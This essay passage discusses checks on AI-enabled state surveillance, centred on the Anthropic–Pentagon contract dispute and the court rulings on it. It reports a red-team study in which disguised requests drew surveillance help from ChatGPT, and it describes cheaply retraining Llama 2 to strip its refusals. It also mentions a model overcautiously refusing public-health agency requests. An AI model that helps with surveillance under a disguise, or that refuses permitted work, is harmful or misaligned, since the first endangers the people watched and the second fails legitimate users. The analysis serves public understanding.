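Most of these limits work only if government officials obey judges. Federal courts in the United States have no police of their own, and the marshals who carry out their orders work for the Justice Department. A president who controlled that department could ignore some rulings, decline to prosecute officials who broke the law, and pardon them for federal crimes. He could also make it harder for Congress to find out. In late 2026 Trump told federal contractors to notify and coordinate with the White House when Congress requests information on their work, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request 'Cannot Be Cut'*.

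Limits last longer when breaking them requires help from people the government doesn't employ. When a surveillance law expires, for example, companies can eventually refuse to hand over data without a valid order. Section 702's transition rule can delay this by nine months. A company can also remove the data, as Google did, and then a change of policy in Washington won't bring it back.

Elections can replace the people who control the enforcers. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and promised close scrutiny of the Pentagon, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026). Yet Jim Himes, the Democrat due to lead the House intelligence committee, urged Republicans to renew Section 702 before the new Congress could rewrite it. A new governing party doesn't necessarily view surveillance differently from the old one, and most voters may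 be content for the government to watch an unpopular minority. Elections protect people only while opponents can campaign safely, which is why the FBI's searches for 19,000 political donors were serious.

Federalism helps limit government surveillance because a president doesn't command state and city police. In the November elections, several cities voted to remove Flock's number-plate readers or to require public approval before installing them, Mother Jones reported. If a city removes its cameras, federal agencies can't request footage from them.

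The press matters most when oversight is secret. The American Prospect (2026) reports that the public learned of the FISA court's March ruling only because the *New York Times* reported it. Journalists need sources, and AI could reduce the number of people who know enough to help them. Suppose each person working on an illegal programme has a one in 1,000 chance of exposing it in a given year, independently of the others. With 1,000 people involved, the chance of at least one leak that year is 63 per cent. If AI lets 20 people do the same work, the chance falls to 2 per cent. A legislature could raise it again by requiring outside inspectors to see what the system does and by protecting people who report abuses.

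## Limits set by those who supply the AI

Most governments can't build a leading AI model, so they have to get one from a company. The company may refuse to help with surveillance that the law allows, or that the law forbids but nobody stops.

### Where a supplier can refuse

A company can set limits in its contract. Its usage policy lists what customers agree not to do, and a customer who breaks it may lose access. To enforce the policy, the company has to know what its customers are doing. It can use software to scan requests for signs of abuse if the model runs on its servers, but it may see nothing if the model runs on the customer's machines.

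Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests, and it keeps that training even when it runs offline. The company's employees can refuse to build or maintain a product, and chip makers can refuse to sell the hardware it needs.

In August 2025 the *Guardian* reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud servers. Microsoft investigated and cut off some of the unit's services in September. But it acted only after journalists exposed the practice, and the *Guardian*'s sources said the unit planned to move the recordings to Amazon.

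### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The biggest test of a supplier's power to refuse is the dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the dispute's history in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, since March 2025. The usage policy that applied to the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. It always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without a human decision. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's requests or technically prevent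 a banned use. Claude Gov gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic couldn't read them.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on autonomous killing and mass surveillance. Amodei said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law wasn't written to address some of what AI makes possible. For example, a model could turn the location data that agencies already buy into a file on nearly everyone, and a promise to use Claude only lawfully might not prevent that.

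In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. On 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the Pentagon's partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that using the Act would have meant treating the company as essential to national security instead of a threat to it.

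Amodei refused. On 27 February Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving those that relied on them up to six months to do so. About an hour later, Hegseth barred all military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. On 3 March he formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws. The next morning Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

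### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic sued in San Francisco and Washington on 9 March. Judge Lin suspended the ban later that month. She wrote that the Pentagon "could just stop using Claude" if it was worried about its chain of command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*.

On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. She found that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law at issue concerns sabotage by an adversary. Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, but the government now conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. It was left arguing that it couldn't trust Anthropic. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose another supplier,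 but not that it could impose such sweeping penalties on Anthropic.

The other designation rested on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, and Anthropic challenged it in the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. In April the court refused to suspend the designation. The judges weighed one company's financial losses against judicial interference in the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

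This law covers the risk that any person may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it not to perform certain tasks, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reported that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but decided that its motives didn't matter. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the law required malicious intent.

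The courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Katsas concluded that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for speaking out. That is a good explanation for ending the contract, but it doesn't explain why Hegseth also tried to stop a contractor from using Claude for non-military work. That order, however, was part of the San Francisco case.

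After the two rulings, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Other federal agencies can still use it. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). Two days later, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

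Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. It still went public on 19 November at a valuation that CNBC put at almost $2 trillion, so a company with enough other customers can survive such a refusal, though one that sold mainly to the government might not. The Pentagon could also manage without Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the military was about to finish moving its classified work to other models.

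### The case for the government

The Pentagon's supporters argue that officials answerable to voters should decide how to fight a war. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, was the only organization to file a brief supporting the government in the appeal. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology can create an operational risk even if it intends no sabotage.

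Katsas took the same worry seriously. He wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down and cause a military operation to fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Michael said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company for permission to make an exception to its limits. An officer under attack would have little time to make such a call.

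The evidence for the operational risk is mixed. Anthropic can't alter or switch off a copy of Claude already on the Pentagon's systems, so it couldn't stop an operation halfway through. But the model could still refuse an order because of its training. In 2025 the commercial version refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic then helped fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each new model before using it, which should catch many such refusals, though probably not all.

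The democratic argument is stronger. Voters can remove a president but not Amodei, and a company allowed to forbid surveillance for good reasons could also refuse, for bad reasons, to help defend the country. However, the government can buy elsewhere what one company declines to sell, so a refusal would come close to a veto only if that company were far ahead of its competitors. The argument also assumes that the law already forbids the abuses voters would want forbidden, and that officials obey it.

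The D.C. Circuit's ruling could affect other suppliers too. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that if the mere ability to manipulate a product is a supply chain risk, the government could use the law against many contractors it dislikes. The ruling matters for mass control because a supplier that trains its model to refuse illegal orders now risks losing its government business. If machines replace the soldiers and others who might disobey such orders, training the machines to refuse would be the nearest substitute for human conscience.

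### What OpenAI and xAI accepted

OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. The contract allows "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said its technology would not be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

After criticism, OpenAI added wording to its contract with the Department of War in March. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), the contract now rules out domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance that uses personal data bought from companies. The Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement. In July OpenAI published principles for all its work with security agencies and police, and these also exclude mass domestic surveillance.

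On paper, OpenAI therefore got much of what Anthropic had lost its contract for insisting on. The ban on using purchased data is stricter than current US law. However, the added clauses forbid only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance of Americans. Under Section 702, agencies collected Americans' messages while targeting foreigners, and officials could argue that using a model to read such messages is not intentional or deliberate surveillance. Transformer's *OpenAI’s Pentagon red lines are a mirage* makes the related objection that US governments have repeatedly stretched what counts as legal to cover mass surveillance. The Intercept (2026) found that OpenAI's muddled statements raised further doubts about what it would do for the government.

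In a leaked memo, Amodei called the safeguards OpenAI had agreed to "safety theater". He was criticising a competitor that had just taken his customer, and Anthropic's own contract had a similar weakness because it couldn't see whether the Pentagon was keeping its promises.

Musk's company xAI has had a Pentagon contract since July 2025. Hegseth's January order covers every contract for AI services, so a new agreement with xAI would have to allow any lawful use. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns as Anthropic.

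### How often ChatGPT refuses

Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested whether the free public version of ChatGPT would help people plan or build surveillance systems. Half of the 110 requests were in plain language, and half disguised the task, for example as fiction or research. A person read every answer and judged whether it gave substantive help.

ChatGPT gave substantive help with 33 of the 55 plain requests. When the researchers added a standard introduction to the 22 others and tried again, it helped with eight more. It helped with 40 of the 55 disguised requests. On the first attempt, it therefore helped with 73 of the 110 requests, or two-thirds. It helped most often with systems that combined several kinds of surveillance (11 of 12 requests), followed by planning physical surveillance (80 per cent), and least often with disinformation and censorship (44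 per cent). Of the 40 helpful answers to disguised requests, 35 neither mentioned legal or ethical concerns nor suggested a less intrusive alternative. In three cases ChatGPT said it was refusing but still supplied code for a narrower version of the task.

These rates apply to the researchers' own list of requests, not to surveillance requests in general. They developed the requests by trying them on ChatGPT and kept types of disguise that had worked, which probably raised the success rate. Some requests could also serve a legitimate purpose, such as connecting an airport's cameras. The website doesn't show which version of the model answers, so others can't repeat the test exactly.

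A secret police force also has engineers who already know most of what they could learn from ChatGPT. It would gain more from a model that read the material it collects. Models are less likely to refuse this work because each piece of it looks harmless. A marketing company, for example, might want much the same labels for social media posts as the surveillance firm S2T did. A more capable model would be better at guessing the purpose, but it would have little evidence of it if the user lied well and split up the work. The company supplying the model can look for patterns across thousands of requests only if it has access to them.

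### Employees who object

In 2017 Google began working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest in 2018, some resigned, and Google let the contract end in 2019. The programme continued with other suppliers, including Palantir. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

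Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic in March 2026, even though their companies stood to gain from its exclusion. They acted in a personal capacity, and the brief didn't change the outcome.

Employees have power because their skills are scarce and a competitor will hire them if they leave. They can also tell journalists or courts what they know. But they can object to a use only if they know about it, and engineers who improve a general model may never learn which agency uses it. Employees would also lose much of their power if AI took over most of their work, just as soldiers would if drones replaced them.

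### Rivals and open-weight models

A ruler needs only one company to agree to supply the AI, whereas an illegal order that needs 500 officers can fail if a few of them refuse. If he can approach ten companies, and each has an 80 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others, the chance that all ten refuse is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. A law that binds every supplier would work much better than letting each decide for itself, but the government whose power it is meant to limit would have to pass it.

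A customer may also be able to get the same model from another supplier. OpenAI banned military use of its models in 2023, but the Pentagon could still use them through Microsoft, which had a licence to the technology and different rules, according to OpenAI employees cited by TechRadar. OpenAI lifted its blanket ban in 2024. A government that has a copy of a model on its own machines could break the contract and keep using the model.

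Suppliers lose all control over an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, because nobody can withdraw the copies. Users can also easily retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In 2023 Simon Lermen and two colleagues spent less than $200 retraining the largest version of Meta's Llama 2, which then refused only about 1 per cent of harmful requests in their tests.

Open-weight models are somewhat less capable than the best closed ones. The research group Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that they were about three months behind on average. Dima (2026), in *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială*, reports that Anthropic now puts its lead over the big Chinese developers, several of which publish their models, at six to twelve months. Anthropic has an interest in how people see that lead, and the two figures measure different things.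 Still, both suggest that a capability only closed models have today will be available without a supplier's consent within about a year.

For much surveillance, a ruler doesn't need to wait even that long. Mali's Lakana 360 already ran on local models, so losing Claude didn't stop it. Refusal by the leading companies matters most for work that only the best models can do, such as breaking into well-defended phones. If a superhuman model could do that, its developer might have a few months to warn others and help them fix the flaws.

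A government could also train its own model without any company's permission and give it whatever loyalties the ruler wanted. To match the leading companies, the government would need skilled researchers and a very large number of advanced chips.

### Chip export controls

Few companies can supply those chips. Nvidia designs many of the best, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing their circuits. In October 2022 the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. These suppliers mostly wanted to keep selling, so the limit comes from their governments.

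Amodei supports strict controls on chip exports because fewer chips would mean weaker Chinese models and fewer copies of them. There is some evidence that the controls have hurt Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

In May 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, called the controls a failure. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent and that the restrictions had encouraged Chinese companies to develop their own chips. His financial stake in the question is at least as large as Amodei's. If he is right, the controls could eventually leave the United States with less influence, because China could equip itself and other dictatorships without American parts. The controls also depend on politics in Washington. In December 2025 Trump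 said he would allow Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chip to approved Chinese customers.

For mass surveillance, the more basic objection is that reading people's words takes few chips. Suppose a government used a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the small Llama model in the persuasion experiments, to read everything that 100 million people say. Reading one token takes about 16 billion operations, twice the number of parameters. An Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might average 40 per cent of that in practice. The sum is then:

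- 2.13 trillion tokens × 16 billion operations = 3.4 × 10²² operations a day
- 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations × 86,400 seconds = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per chip a day
- 3.4 × 10²² ÷ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ = about 1,000 chips

Monitoring China's whole population would take about 14,000 chips, or 42,000 if each were a third as fast, and a large data centre holds more than that. Transcribing the speech or using a bigger model would take more, but export controls can't stop a large state from reading its people's messages. These controls could do more to limit the training of superhuman models, or the millions of fast copies that Amodei imagines. They might also constrain a small dictatorship with no chip industry, although it could rent computers abroad.

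### When the supplier is the danger

A company that refuses to help a government could still misuse its own models. It can run versions that aren't trained to refuse requests, its usage policy binds only its customers, and it can read many of the conversations people have with its assistant. Amodei ranks AI companies last among the actors he fears, but several of the limits on governments, including the Fourth Amendment, wouldn't apply to these companies.

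Competition gives users some protection, because they can leave a company they distrust. Employees can expose abuses, and a government can inspect the company or take it to court. This last check works only if the government is strong enough to restrain the company, but a government that can easily override the company's refusals makes them useless. If Hegseth had successfully used the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, the company could no longer have refused. But if one company pulled far ahead of the others, the government might depend on it too heavily to punish it.

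Companies may also change their policies. Anthropic now has public shareholders, some of whom may want it to win back the Pentagon's business. OpenAI went from banning military use to supplying the military in classified settings. It now says companies should help inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", and supports legislation on the highest-risk uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A law against using AI for mass domestic surveillance would still apply even if every supplier wanted the contract, as long as courts could enforce it and Congress didn't repeal it.
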